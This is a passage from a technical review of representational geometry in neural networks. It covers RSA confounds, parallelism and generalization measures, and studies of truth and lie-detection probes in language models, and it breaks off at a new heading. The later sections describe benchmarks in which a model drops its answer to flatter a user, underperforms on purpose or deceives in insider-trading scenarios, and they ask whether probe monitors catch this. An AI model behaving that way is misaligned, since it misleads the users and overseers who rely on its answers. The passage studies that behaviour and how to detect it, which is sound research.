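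A non-significant difference does not prove that the first two scores are equal. But according to the supplement to *Some pitfalls*, the patch-reading networks scored higher than the ordinary ones when the researchers compared single images instead of categories. A network that had learned nothing about faces or fruits could therefore score as high on similarity to a monkey's visual cortex as one that recognized them.

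The experiment is weaker evidence about existing studies, because the researchers copied the patch positions from the answer they wanted to match, and the monkeys saw the images without patches. In a further experiment with a weaker assumption, the researchers placed a single pixel by hand so that its positions followed an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with animate things nearer to one another than to inanimate things, and faces nearer to other faces than to bodies. Networks that relied on this pixel matched human visual cortex about as well as ordinary networks did (p = 0.647 for the difference), while networks trained with randomly placed pixels scored lower. Colour, texture and shape may all follow such a hierarchy in real images, so a misleading match could arise without deliberate engineering.

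Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether confounds of this kind explain earlier results. Using the same monkey data, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) found that much of the networks' success at predicting the monkeys' neural activity came from the backgrounds of the images instead of the objects. This is some evidence of a similar confound in real data, although they measured prediction rather than RSA.

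The choice of test items can also create or remove a match. In a simulation, Dujmović and colleagues compared a system that represents points by the straight-line distances between them with one that uses the angles between them. The two systems had very similar matrices for clusters around (1, 8) and (8, 1), but not for clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are far apart but lie in the same direction from the origin. A high score on one set of statements therefore doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

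A revised version of *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* objects to inferring similar mechanisms from similar geometry, but says its results are "not an indictment of RSA per se". It recommends more varied data sets and controlled experiments.

Defenders of neural networks as models of vision have replied to a wider critique by the same group. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), co-written by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, one of the developers of RSA, argues that a good model should explain both natural vision and designed laboratory experiments. It also points out that neural networks make testable predictions for any image. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answer that few of their critics discussed confounds at all, though they credit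 Golan and colleagues with stressing the value of varied designs. Both sides accept the need for controlled experiments. They disagree mainly about how much a good match on uncontrolled images is worth, and the patch experiment supports the sceptics on that point.

### Concepts in a language model

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, applied both RSA and the PS to the language model Llama 3 70B. They gave the model some worked examples, then a description of a different everyday object, and asked for the matching word. They recorded the activation in the second-to-last layer just before the word. They then compared the arrangement of concepts after different numbers of examples with the arrangement after 120 examples. For the PS, they took the difference between two concepts' activations in each of the two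 settings, computed the cosine between these differences, and averaged the cosines over all pairs of concepts.

| | 1 example | 24 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Correct words | 79.5% | 89.5% |
| RSA score against 120 examples | 0.800 | 0.970 |
| PS against 120 examples | 0.840 | 0.974 |

Both scores compare the model with itself, not with people. Xu and colleagues conclude that the model has a context-independent structure of concepts, but their contexts differed only in the preceding examples. The description of each object stayed the same, so activations that mostly reflected its wording would also score highly. A stricter test would compare activations for different descriptions of the same object. Xu and colleagues did try reworded descriptions, and the model still found the right word 83% of the time, but that result concerns the model's answers, not the geometry of its activations.

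The comparison with people used other measures. In one task, people had seen pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. Similarities between the model's activations predicted 52.4% of their choices. Guessing would give 33.3%, and disagreement among people limits any prediction to about 67.7%. The model's similarities also correlated at 0.776 with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are, and its activations helped predict brain scans of three people looking at pictures. Its predictions of odd-one-out choices failed most often when people had relied on colour. The model and the people therefore agree on much of the overall pattern of similarities but differ in at least one of the features that produce it.

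A good fit to such choices is also weak evidence about which model is right. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tests this by simulating judgements from each of several candidate models, then checking which candidate fits them best. Even with millions of judgements, the best-fitting candidate was the model that generated the data in less than 80% of cases.

### Manifold capacity

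Another measure of whole arrangements, *manifold capacity*, does take the scatter within each category into account. A *manifold* here is the set of all activations for one category, such as every false statement about geography. To define the capacity, give each of P categories a random label, + or −, and ask whether a linear decoder can put every point of every category on the correct side. With few categories it almost always can, and with many it almost never can. The capacity is the number of categories at which success gives way to failure, divided by the number of dimensions:

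α = P*/N

If every category is a single point at a random position, the capacity α is 2. Scatter within the categories lowers α. A capacity of 0.1 in a layer with 1,000 units means a linear decoder can sort about 100 categories according to randomly assigned labels.

High capacity does not imply an abstract format, because capacity is measured with random labels and a decoder trained on every category. In this respect, it is more like SD than CCGP. Suppose a layer has a tight cloud of true statements and a tight cloud of false ones for each of 20 topics, all at random positions in 1,000 dimensions, as in the random arrangement from the background section. A decoder can split the 40 clouds into almost any two groups, but a decoder trained to separate true from false on ten topics is at chance on the other ten.

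If we moved the clouds so that a single direction separated true from false in every topic, and topic added its own separate contribution, the decoder would transfer across topics. A linear decoder would then be unable to learn some of the random labellings, such as the exclusive-or of truth and topic for any two topics.

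## Small networks whose task is known

Researchers who train a small network choose its task, so they know which variables it has to compute. They can then check whether CCGP and the PS identify those variables, which they can't do for a monkey's hippocampus or a large language model. They can also study what kind of training produces an abstract format.

### A network that reads digits

Bernardi and colleagues tested their measures on a network given images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8. It had two hidden layers of 100 units each and learned to report whether a digit was odd or even and whether it was above 4. With the eight digits as conditions, there are again 35 dichotomies. Nothing in the images favours one dichotomy over another, except accidental resemblances such as that between a 1 and a 7.

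In the second hidden layer, a decoder could read every dichotomy almost perfectly (SD was 0.96), but only parity and size had a significant CCGP or PS. In one of the 16 parity tests, a decoder is trained to separate 3, 5 and 7 from 4, 6 and 8, then tested on 1 and 2. Decoders could also separate 1, 2, 5 and 6 from the other digits, but for this grouping, accuracy on held-out digits was not significantly better than chance.

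The measures therefore identified the two variables in the task, which ordinary decoding could not have done. This was an easy test, because the network had to output both variables and the researchers looked at the layer just before the output. The context in the monkeys' task is harder to find because it is neither an input nor an output. When Bernardi and colleagues trained networks on a simulated version of that task, the results varied between runs, with context becoming abstract in the last layer in a considerable fraction of them.

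### Several tasks from tangled inputs

The digit network did not need an abstract format, because a linear readout can also separate conditions at random positions. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) studies why such a format appears anyway. A first network turned five continuous hidden variables into a tangled code with about 190 effective dimensions, in which only about 4% of the units were active at a time. A second network learned several yes-or-no tasks from this code. Each task divided the five-dimensional space of hidden variables with its own random flat boundary, so the answer depended on a weighted sum of those variables.

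Johnston and Fusi measured abstraction in two ways, each time fitting a decoder on one half of the space and testing it on the other. *Classifier generalization*, which is close to CCGP, is the decoder's accuracy on a yes-or-no grouping that was not among the training tasks. *Regression generalization* measures how well a linear formula predicts the value of a hidden variable. It is stricter because the spacing of the points must carry over to the other half, as well as their side of the boundary.

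With a single task, the network's activity collapsed onto one line and lost most of its information about the hidden variables. Both measures approached their maximum once there were more tasks than variables. The table shows how many tasks this took.

| Training tasks | Tasks needed for classifier accuracy above 90% | Tasks needed for regression r² above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| One answer much more common than the other | 9 | 9 |
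| Each example labelled for only one task | 11 | 14 |
| Each task covers only part of the space | 14 | 14 |

The tangled code already allowed a linear readout to learn these tasks, so the second network could have kept that format. To explain why it did not, Johnston and Fusi look at the training loss of a simplified version with P tasks:

L = ½ Σᵢ [sign(aᵢ·x) − wᵢ·r(x)]², summed over tasks i = 1 to P

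Here x holds the five hidden values, aᵢ defines the boundary of task i, r(x) is the activity of the hidden layer and wᵢ holds the readout weights. All the correct answers depend on the same five values, so they vary mainly along five dimensions even with 15 tasks. Training strengthens a component of r(x) with about five dimensions, because that component helps with every task.

Abstraction fails when the tasks have no such common structure. Johnston and Fusi divided the space into blocks and, for each task, randomly assigned each block to "yes" or "no". Networks trained only on these irregular tasks did not recover the five variables. But adding 45 irregular tasks to 15 ordinary ones reduced abstraction only moderately. The network kept the shared structure and added small distortions for the irregular tasks, much like the distorted box in the recordings from monkeys.

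The two measures can also give different results. With inputs that folded back on themselves most tightly, classifier generalization stayed high but regression generalization was at chance. Similarly, a decoder that correctly sorts requests into harmful and harmless in a new setting may not indicate how harmful each one is.

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) supports the link between tasks and abstraction with a theory and experiments on other kinds of network. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, generalized almost perfectly once there were at least as many tasks as hidden variables, while recurrent networks did less well. Networks trained with more noise had more abstract representations, even though their accuracy on the training tasks was lower, in the low 90s percent. Training accuracy is therefore not a reliable sign of abstract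 representations.

*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) tested a network on tasks that each combined three rules, with 64 possible combinations. Before any training, the network got 23% of answers right, while guessing gives 25%. After it had learned the rules one at a time, it had a higher parallelism score (PS) and got 31.5% right on the combinations without further training. PS and accuracy rose together as the network learned the individual rules. Both could improve with practice without either causing the other, so the correlation is weak evidence that parallel directions help.

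Johnston and Fusi predict that if an animal's tasks depend on only three of five variables, those three will become abstract and the other two will be merely decodable. If language models follow the same rule, whether a model represents truth or honesty abstractly should depend on how many different predictions that concept helps with during training.

### How parallel directions develop in training

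Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, derive an exact formula for how parallel the coding directions become in a simpler network. It has two binary variables, say shape and colour, and equally many examples of all four combinations. The network is linear, which means that each layer computes only weighted sums. Two more assumptions make the equations solvable:

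- The output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden activity, as if they learned much faster than the rest of the network.
- Swapping the two shapes, or the two colours, leaves the geometry of the inputs and of the targets unchanged. The effects of shape, colour and their interaction are then perpendicular to one another.

Let ν be the squared length of the interaction divided by the squared length of shape's own effect. In the background example ν is k², so the PS is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). If ν_x is the value for the inputs and ν_y the value for the targets, the PS of shape at the end of training is

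PS = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

In the example, the hidden layer's k ends up as the geometric mean of the inputs' k and the targets' k. Suppose the inputs have k = 2, so the code for shape reverses between colours (PS = −0.6), and the targets have k = 1/8. The hidden layer then ends with k = √(2 × 1/8) = 0.5 and a PS of 0.6. With more hidden layers, the targets have more influence on the last one. With three, the last layer ends with k = 2^(1/4) × (1/8)^(3/4) = 0.25 and a PS of 0.88.

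If the targets encode shape and colour separately, ν_y is 0 and the final PS is 1 whatever the inputs look like. The digit network was close to this case because it had separate outputs for parity and size. A language model's targets are the next words of a text, and Yang and colleagues note that ν_y may then be too large to ignore.

The PS also depends on when training stops. When ν_x ν_y is below 1 and the PS starts below its final value, the PS rises above that value before settling back to it. Smaller initial weights bring the PS closer to 1 during this phase and keep it there for longer, so a researcher could easily mistake the phase for the final state.

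To connect the PS with CCGP, Yang and colleagues approximate the accuracy of a decoder that is fitted on one colour and tested on the other as

accuracy ≈ Φ(d · PS / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the two shapes' centres in the new colour and σ is the noise along the decoder's direction. At k = 0.5 and σ = 1, this gives 0.75, as in the background section's table. The formula assumes that the threshold lies midway between the two new centres, so it leaves out errors from a misplaced threshold.

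Real networks apply a nonlinear function to each weighted sum. The results stay close to the linear theory when this function is S-shaped, but the inputs matter much more when it is ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer, perfectly separate targets guarantee a final PS of 1 only if the inputs' ν is at most 1. The PS approaches −1 as the interaction dominates the inputs more, so training on perfectly separate targets doesn't rule out a reversed code.

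Yang and colleagues also prove that neither kind of function can raise the PS above that of the weighted sums that go into it. They tested whether this carries over to Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, by removing the nonlinear function from the block just before the activations they measured. The test used 18 pairs of languages, with 80 word pairs for each (such as "man" and "hombre"). The PS rose for all 18, and a decoder's accuracy on held-out conditions rose or stayed the same for 17, with an average gain of about one percentage point. These changes are in the direction the theory predicts, but the practical benefit is small. The proof does not cover the function that Gemma uses, and extending the theory to deep nonlinear networks remains difficult.

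### Separate factors without labels

In these experiments, the labels specified which variables mattered. Language models learn mostly by predicting text, without such labels. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether prediction alone can separate the variables. They ran five independent hidden processes side by side, each emitting one of three or four symbols at every step. They replaced each combination of five symbols with its own arbitrary token, 432 in all, so nothing in a token showed that it stood for five symbols. Small transformers learned to predict the next token.

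To predict as well as possible, a model has to track what earlier tokens reveal about each process, which takes two numbers per process. Tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination of their states takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. After training, 11 dimensions held 95% of the variance of the activations. A model that tracked every combination would have needed 135 for the same share. The result also held in a model with 480 units per layer, which had room for all 242 dimensions. When Shai and colleagues varied one process at a time, the activations moved mainly within a separate plane for each process, and these planes were nearly perpendicular to each other.

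Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they are independent. Shai and colleagues also tested a case where it does lose information, by replacing some tokens at random. Because a predictor can't tell which tokens are genuine, evidence about one process becomes relevant to the others, and separate tracking predicts less well. Even so, the transformers first compressed their activity to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With little noise they stayed there, and with more noise they later used more dimensions. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less consistent tendency.

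This suggests that transformers tend to separate variables even when they aren't explicitly trained to, which would help any detector that has to work across topics. But these were tiny models trained on artificial data. Counting the dimensions that hold 95% of the variance also doesn't show what the remaining 5% does, and a network can use a small share of its variance for something important.

### Equal accuracy, unequal strength

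In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen, Chan and Hermann trained networks to report two unrelated features of a list of 32 binary inputs through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd, which a network can't work out from any three of the four. The networks learned to report both features perfectly, even for new lists. The last step therefore used both features in the same way, and the researchers examined the layer just before it.

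They measured the strength of a feature by the share of the variance in the activations that it explains:

R² = 1 − (variance left after accounting for the feature) / (total variance)

In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. If a feature is present half the time, the share of variance it explains (R²) is proportional to the squared distance between the average activations with and without it. That distance, which is the length of the feature's coding direction, was therefore about three times (√10) as large for the easy feature as for the hard one.

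The network did use the weaker direction. By adding a multiple of each feature's coding direction to the activations, Lampinen and colleagues could flip the network's answer about the hard feature for every input without changing its answer about the easy one, and vice versa. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change to the activations. A weak geometric signal is therefore not evidence that a network doesn't use a concept.

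The gap has at least two causes. One is the order of learning, since the network learned the easy feature almost at once. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A second is that a network can compute the hard feature through many different intermediate steps, each of which leaves a different pattern in the activations. The gap disappeared when the researchers trained the network on the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by all 16 patterns of that feature's four inputs.

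Features present in 10% of the examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network's outputs were correct for both. Part of this difference comes from how variance is calculated. If the averages with and without the feature are a distance d apart, a feature present in a share p of the examples contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance, which is 0.09d² for the rare feature and 0.25d² for the common one. Dishonesty would look weaker for the same reason in a data set with few lies.

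The direction of the bias is hard to predict in other networks. Transformers tended to represent a feature more strongly if it came earlier in the output or had more possible values. Image networks without shortcut connections between layers represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. Networks with such connections represented shape most strongly, although they also learned colour first. When each image contained three objects, both kinds of image network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape.

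Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, explain part of the problem mathematically. In a two-layer linear network with weights W₁ and W₂, any invertible matrix A can change the hidden layer without changing the output:

W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x

For instance, A could multiply the third coordinate of the background example by 4, and the next layer could divide it by 4. That would turn k = 0.5 into k = 2 and a PS of 0.6 into −0.6, but the network would still give the same answers. Only perfectly parallel directions stay parallel under every such change. Braun and colleagues find that robustness to noise in the weights makes the hidden layer reflect the task, because the network can then no longer stretch coordinates arbitrarily in one layer and compensate in the next. Good generalization and robustness to noisy inputs don't have this effect.

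### What the imbalance does to the measures

Differences in strength can make RSA comparisons between networks misleading. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a network that computed both features looked very similar to one that computed only the easy feature. Networks trained on the same hard tasks could look less similar to one another than to networks trained only on easy tasks with the same inputs. Together with the patch experiments described earlier, these results show that RSA can give high scores to networks that use different features and low scores to networks that perform the same task.

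Compressing the activations can remove the weak feature altogether. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the two directions with the most variance, the network's output was still perfectly accurate for the easy feature but at chance for the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four directions. *Sparse autoencoders*, a popular tool for breaking a language model's activations into interpretable parts, may have a similar bias, because their training favors reproducing the directions with high variance.

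CCGP can also miss a weak feature when the conditions form a skewed parallelogram, like the one in the background section. Let u be the effect of the strong feature and r the effect of the weak one, with no interaction between them. Fit a decoder for the weak feature on cases where the strong feature is present, then test it where the strong feature is absent. Removing the strong feature shifts every score by −2u·r. The decoder gives all the new cases the same answer if this shift is larger than |r|² in either direction. With u √10 times as long as r, that happens when the cosine between the two directions is larger in size than

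1/(2√10) ≈ 0.16.

If the directions are more than about 9 degrees from perpendicular, the weak feature's decoder drops to an accuracy of 0.5. Its AUROC within the new cases is still 1, as in the earlier parallelogram. The strong feature's decoder would drop to 0.5 only if the cosine exceeded 1.58, which is impossible. The network's own output layer avoids the problem because it was trained on all the conditions.

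The strength of a signal is also an unreliable guide to its importance. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) distinguishes the information in a representation from what later steps use. It cites work on human vision in which decoders could read an object's category from many parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorized the object. In Lampinen and colleagues' networks, the easy feature explained about ten times as much variance as the hard one but determined only one of two equally important answers.

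The imbalance also affects what new detectors learn. Lampinen and colleagues trained classifiers on the networks' activations to predict a new label that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When tested on cases where the two features disagreed, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy one. Similarly, if the lies in a lie detector's training data also differ from the truths in something simpler, such as length or topic, the detector could learn mainly that difference, even if the model also represents dishonesty.

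### What analysis can still do

In the networks that Lampinen and colleagues studied, the strong features did affect behaviour, and networks that looked similar did share some of their computations, so the researchers don't conclude that studying representations is hopeless. But the biases could make an account of what a network computes incomplete. They warn of a "streetlight effect", in which researchers concentrate on features that are easy to detect and overlook others that matter just as much. Their extreme example is homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing with encrypted data without decrypting it. It is too slow for many practical uses, but it shows that a system can use information systematically even when no simple decoder can read it.

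Interventions such as steering help only partly, because researchers usually choose which direction to test with the same biased tools. A strong push along one direction can also mask the effects of others. Ignoring differences in strength would not solve the problem, because most of the dimensions in a layer may have no effect on the output. In the two-feature network, at most two dimensions can matter to the last step. The corrections that removed the gap between the easy and hard features required retraining the network and knowing in advance exactly what it computed.

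They mainly recommend starting with a thorough description of the system's behaviour, then checking how much of it the known features explain. In the two-feature network, a researcher who had found only the easy feature would see that steering along its direction never changed the network's second answer, and would know to look for another feature.

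## True and false statements across domains

Johnston and Fusi's small networks came to represent variables abstractly when those variables helped with enough of their tasks. A language model trains on encyclopedias, novels and arguments, so it is hard to know in advance whether truth helps with enough of its predictions for the model to represent it abstractly too. Researchers have had to test trained models, and since 2023 their tests have given conflicting results.

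### The dispute over a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, argued for a direction shared across domains. They wrote simple statements from templates, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y", and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement. In the two larger models, decoders fitted to number comparisons classified English translations of Spanish words as correct or incorrect with more than 95% accuracy.

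Surface wording does not explain most of this transfer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) compared Marks and Tegmark's decoders, which use the model's activations, with a baseline that uses only the text of the statements. The baseline scored 0.49 and the decoders 0.97. Transfer from "larger than" to "smaller than" was an exception, where the baseline scored 0.07 and the decoders 0.55. A large first number makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false, so a classifier that relies on it gets the new statements wrong.

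Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found a more basic failure, on negated statements. They trained small neural networks to classify statements as true or false from the activations of a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters. Accuracy was 0.81 to 0.83 on scientific facts, a topic left out of training, but only 0.37 to 0.41 on negated versions of such facts. Adding the original facts and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 0.53 to 0.60. They concluded that the classifiers had probably learned something that correlates with truth in positive statements, rather than truth itself.

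*Probing the Geometry of Truth* suggests that such failures depend more on the language model than on the classifier. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) showed that the layer also matters in Llama 3.1 8B. A decoder fitted to statements about cities gave almost perfectly reversed answers on their negations in layers 4 to 10, but transferred well in the middle layers.

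Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, took the opposite side from Marks and Tegmark. They used seven sets of questions, from trivia to biology and mathematics, and fitted decoders to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Decoders transferred among the trivia sets but did much worse between most other pairs. Most cosines between the decoders' weights were below 0.5, which Azizian and colleagues call near-orthogonal. (That is generous, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02.)

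The studies disagree partly because they measure two different variables. Poulis and colleagues point out that some decode whether a statement the model reads is true, while others decode whether an answer it writes is correct. A model could represent the truth of statements it reads in the same way in every domain and still have no common signal for its own mistakes.

Difficulty limits how well a decoder transfers, even for statements the model reads. Poulis and colleagues fitted a decoder to claims about how many of two listed cities are in a given country. Its AUROC was 0.57 on lists of five cities, although a decoder fitted to the longer lists reached 0.82.

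### Ten data sets

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, propose that both sides are right, because a model has some directions that encode truth in every domain, some that encode it in only one, and others in between. They tested this on ten data sets.

| Data set | Example or source | Which cases count as false or dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | "A triangle has three sides" | Altered claims |
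| Empirical | "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" | Altered claims |
| Logical | "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C" | Altered claims |
| Fictional | "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" | Altered claims |
| Ethical | Short descriptions of actions, each judged wrong or not wrong | Incorrect judgements |
| Sycophantic lying | Science and mathematics questions with a user's opinion | The model drops its own answer for the user's |
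| Expectation-inverted lying | Statements made under an instruction to be dishonest | True statements |
| Three earlier benchmarks | Insider trading, deliberate underperformance, role-play | The model's own deceptive replies |

For the first four sets, Gemini 3 Pro wrote true claims and then made false versions by inserting "not", changing a number or substituting wrong information. The researchers removed poor or ambiguous examples by hand, which left about 600 true and 600 false claims per set. They presented each claim to the tested model as the model's own reply to "Please tell me a fact". For the ethical set, they took 4,000 short examples from an existing collection.

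To build the sycophancy set, the researchers first asked the model a multiple-choice question with no further context and treated its answer as its belief. They then asked again, adding a short biography of an expert user and the answer that the user favoured. If the model switched to the user's answer, as Llama 3.3 70B did in 8.5% of cases, the reply counted as a lie. The honest counterpart used the same question and biography, but the user favoured the model's original answer. Because the model agrees with the user in both cases, a decoder can't tell lies from honest replies by detecting agreement.

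In the expectation-inverted set, ordinary true and false statements follow the prompt "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". Because the user has asked for false statements, these are labelled honest and true statements are labelled lies.

The first four sets contain "not" mainly in false claims, which gives decoders a shortcut that transfers between sets. The ethical set partly protects against this because its replies are either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong", and which is correct depends on the action.

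The sycophancy labels may also be wrong, because a professor's opinion is evidence, and a model that changes its answer because of it may have been persuaded. Its reply would then be sincere, and a decoder for falsehood should not flag it. To reduce this problem, Ying and colleagues kept only cases where the model had been more than 50% confident in its first answer. In a second version, they kept only cases where that answer was correct. The two versions gave similar results, but neither rules out persuasion.

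### Where decoders transfer

The main results come from layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B, with activations averaged over the tokens of the reply.

| Decoder fitted to | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Any one data set | New examples from the same set | Above 0.95 |
| Definitional | Empirical | 0.99 |
| Any of the five kinds of truth | Sycophantic or inverted lying | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | Definitional | 0.60 |
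| Inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All data sets together | Each data set | About as high as the best single-set decoder |

Decoders fitted to the five kinds of truth transferred well among them and also worked on some of the earlier benchmarks. Ying and colleagues chose the layer and the type of decoder by average transfer among the kinds of truth, so those scores are somewhat inflated. That choice can't explain the failures on the two kinds of lying, which matter more to anyone building a monitor. The score of 0.28 is below chance at least partly because the inverted labels are the opposite of factual truth. If true statements in that set counted as honest, the same decoder would score 0.72.

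Ying and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as confirmation that general truth directions exist. They argue that failed transfer between pairs of domains shows only that training on a single domain didn't find these directions.

### Comparing decoders by their scores

To explain the pattern of transfer, Ying and colleagues compared the decoders' directions with a *covariance-weighted cosine*, which they call Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Let w_A be the weights of a decoder fitted to domain A, w_B the weights of one fitted to domain B, and Σ the covariance matrix of the activations in B. The plain and weighted cosines are

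plain = (w_A·w_B) / (|w_A| |w_B|)

weighted = (w_A·Σw_B) / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)).

The weighted cosine is the ordinary correlation between the two decoders' scores on the texts of domain B. Each text gets two scores, w_A·x and w_B·x. Their covariance is w_A·Σw_B, their variances are w_A·Σw_A and w_B·Σw_B, and the weighted cosine is the covariance divided by the square root of the product of the variances.

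A plain cosine can mislead because it counts every dimension equally, including those in which the texts hardly differ. Suppose the first of two uncorrelated dimensions has a variance of 1 and the second a variance of 0.01. Decoders with weights (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a plain cosine of −0.6, which looks like a reversal. Their scores have a correlation of

(1 − 4 × 0.01) / (1 + 4 × 0.01) = 0.92,

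so they rank the texts in nearly the same order. The opposite mistake is also possible. With weights (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) and a variance of 100 in the second dimension, the plain cosine is 0.92 and the correlation is −0.6.

Language models have many dimensions in which activations barely vary. Ying and colleagues estimate that their data effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Training a decoder barely constrains its weights in the other dimensions. Suppose two decoders share a useful component of length 1, and each also has a component of length 3 in dimensions where nothing varies, with these two extra components orthogonal to each other. The decoders' plain cosine is then 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1, even though either can replace the other.

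Differences in noise can also make decoders from two domains point in different directions, even when the coding directions are identical. Marks and Tegmark note that, under standard assumptions, logistic regression finds the difference between the average true and false activations, multiplied by the inverse of the covariance within each class. Suppose the difference between the averages is (1, 0) in both domains, and the noise in the two dimensions has equal variance but a correlation of 0.8 in one domain and −0.8 in the other. The decoders' weights are then proportional to (1, −0.8) and (1, 0.8). Their plain cosine similarity is 0.22, although the parallelism score (PS) is 1.

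Across all pairs of data sets, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), and the plain cosine accounted for 56%. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found similar results in other models, layers and subjects in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026). R² was never below 0.93 for the weighted cosine but fell as low as 0.06 for the plain cosine.

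They also derived why the relation is so close. Let s be the distance between a decoder's average scores for true and false texts in the new domain, divided by the standard deviation of the scores within each group. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution,

AUROC = Φ(s/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now suppose that the decoder fitted to the new domain separates true from false almost perfectly. Its score is then little more than the label, +1 or −1, so the weighted cosine is close to the correlation between the first decoder's scores and the label. With equally many true and false texts, the covariance of score and label is s/2 and the variance of the score is 1 + s²/4, in units of the variance within each group. Hence

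weighted cosine ≈ (s/2) / √(1 + s²/4) = s / √(4 + s²).

| s | AUROC | Weighted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.24 | −0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Both columns level off at about the same rate, so AUROC is nearly linear in weighted cosine (AUROC ≈ 0.5 + 0.56 × weighted cosine).

This derivation shows that the weighted cosine is nearly another way of scoring the decoder on the new domain. Computing it requires labelled texts from that domain, which a researcher could use to measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine and the AUROC should match closely whether models have one truth direction or many, so the R² of 0.98 doesn't show which is true or explain why transfer to sycophancy fails. The relation also weakens when one class is much rarer than the other, as lies usually are in practice, or when the reference direction is a plain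 difference of averages.

The weighted cosine weakens one argument for separate directions. Azizian and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.59 between the plain cosine and transfer, and Ying and colleagues attribute this to the plain cosine being a poor measure. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) makes a similar claim of "task-orthogonality" from plain cosines, none of them above 0.31 in five models. Such figures are weak evidence of whether decoders share what they need to transfer. This criticism does not affect the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured, because those do not depend on any cosine.

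### Before and after chat training

Developers turn a *base model*, trained only to predict text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations and human preferences. Ying and colleagues fitted decoders to the four non-ethical kinds of truth and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in their respective chat versions. The decoders' directions were also more similar in the base models. The same change appeared in the Qwen models only when the researchers penalized large decoder weights more strongly.

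They suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The comparison can't establish that, because chat training changes behaviour and geometry together. If this training also makes a model more willing to accept an expert's opinion, more of the supposed lies would be sincere, which would reduce transfer.

### Removing directions one at a time

Joint training finds directions that work in every domain, but it can't show whether other directions work in only one. To look for these domain-specific directions, Ying and colleagues used *iterative nullspace projection*. They fit a decoder, removed its direction from every activation, fit another decoder to what remained, and repeated the process.

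They first did this with all domains together, which gave five perpendicular directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading, and the later ones also worked across domains. They then removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains. Finally, they fitted decoders to each domain separately, and these were accurate in their own domain but mostly near chance in the others.

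The five directions that work in every domain may all reflect a single coding direction for truth. Logistic regression tilts its weights away from noise, as in the example with correlated noise above, so removing the direction of the weights leaves part of the coding direction for the next decoder to use. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that this method is not ideal for erasing a concept. The domain-specific directions could reflect patterns in a data set, such as how Gemini falsifies claims about fiction, instead of a kind of truth.

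A second experiment used LEACE, a method that removes all linearly decodable information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. After the researchers erased one kind of truth, new decoders for the other kinds were still almost perfect in their own domains. But some no longer transferred to domains where such decoders had worked before the erasure, and which transfers failed depended on the kind erased. A single direction shared by all the domains would not produce this pattern.

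The researchers also fitted a model that divides the activation space into parts, each used by a particular set of domains. Parts used by three to six domains got the largest shares. The fit favours shared parts by design, because the penalty for a part is the same however many domains use it. The small share given to parts used by only one domain is therefore weaker evidence than the finding that no part used by every domain got most of the space.

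### Steering along truth directions

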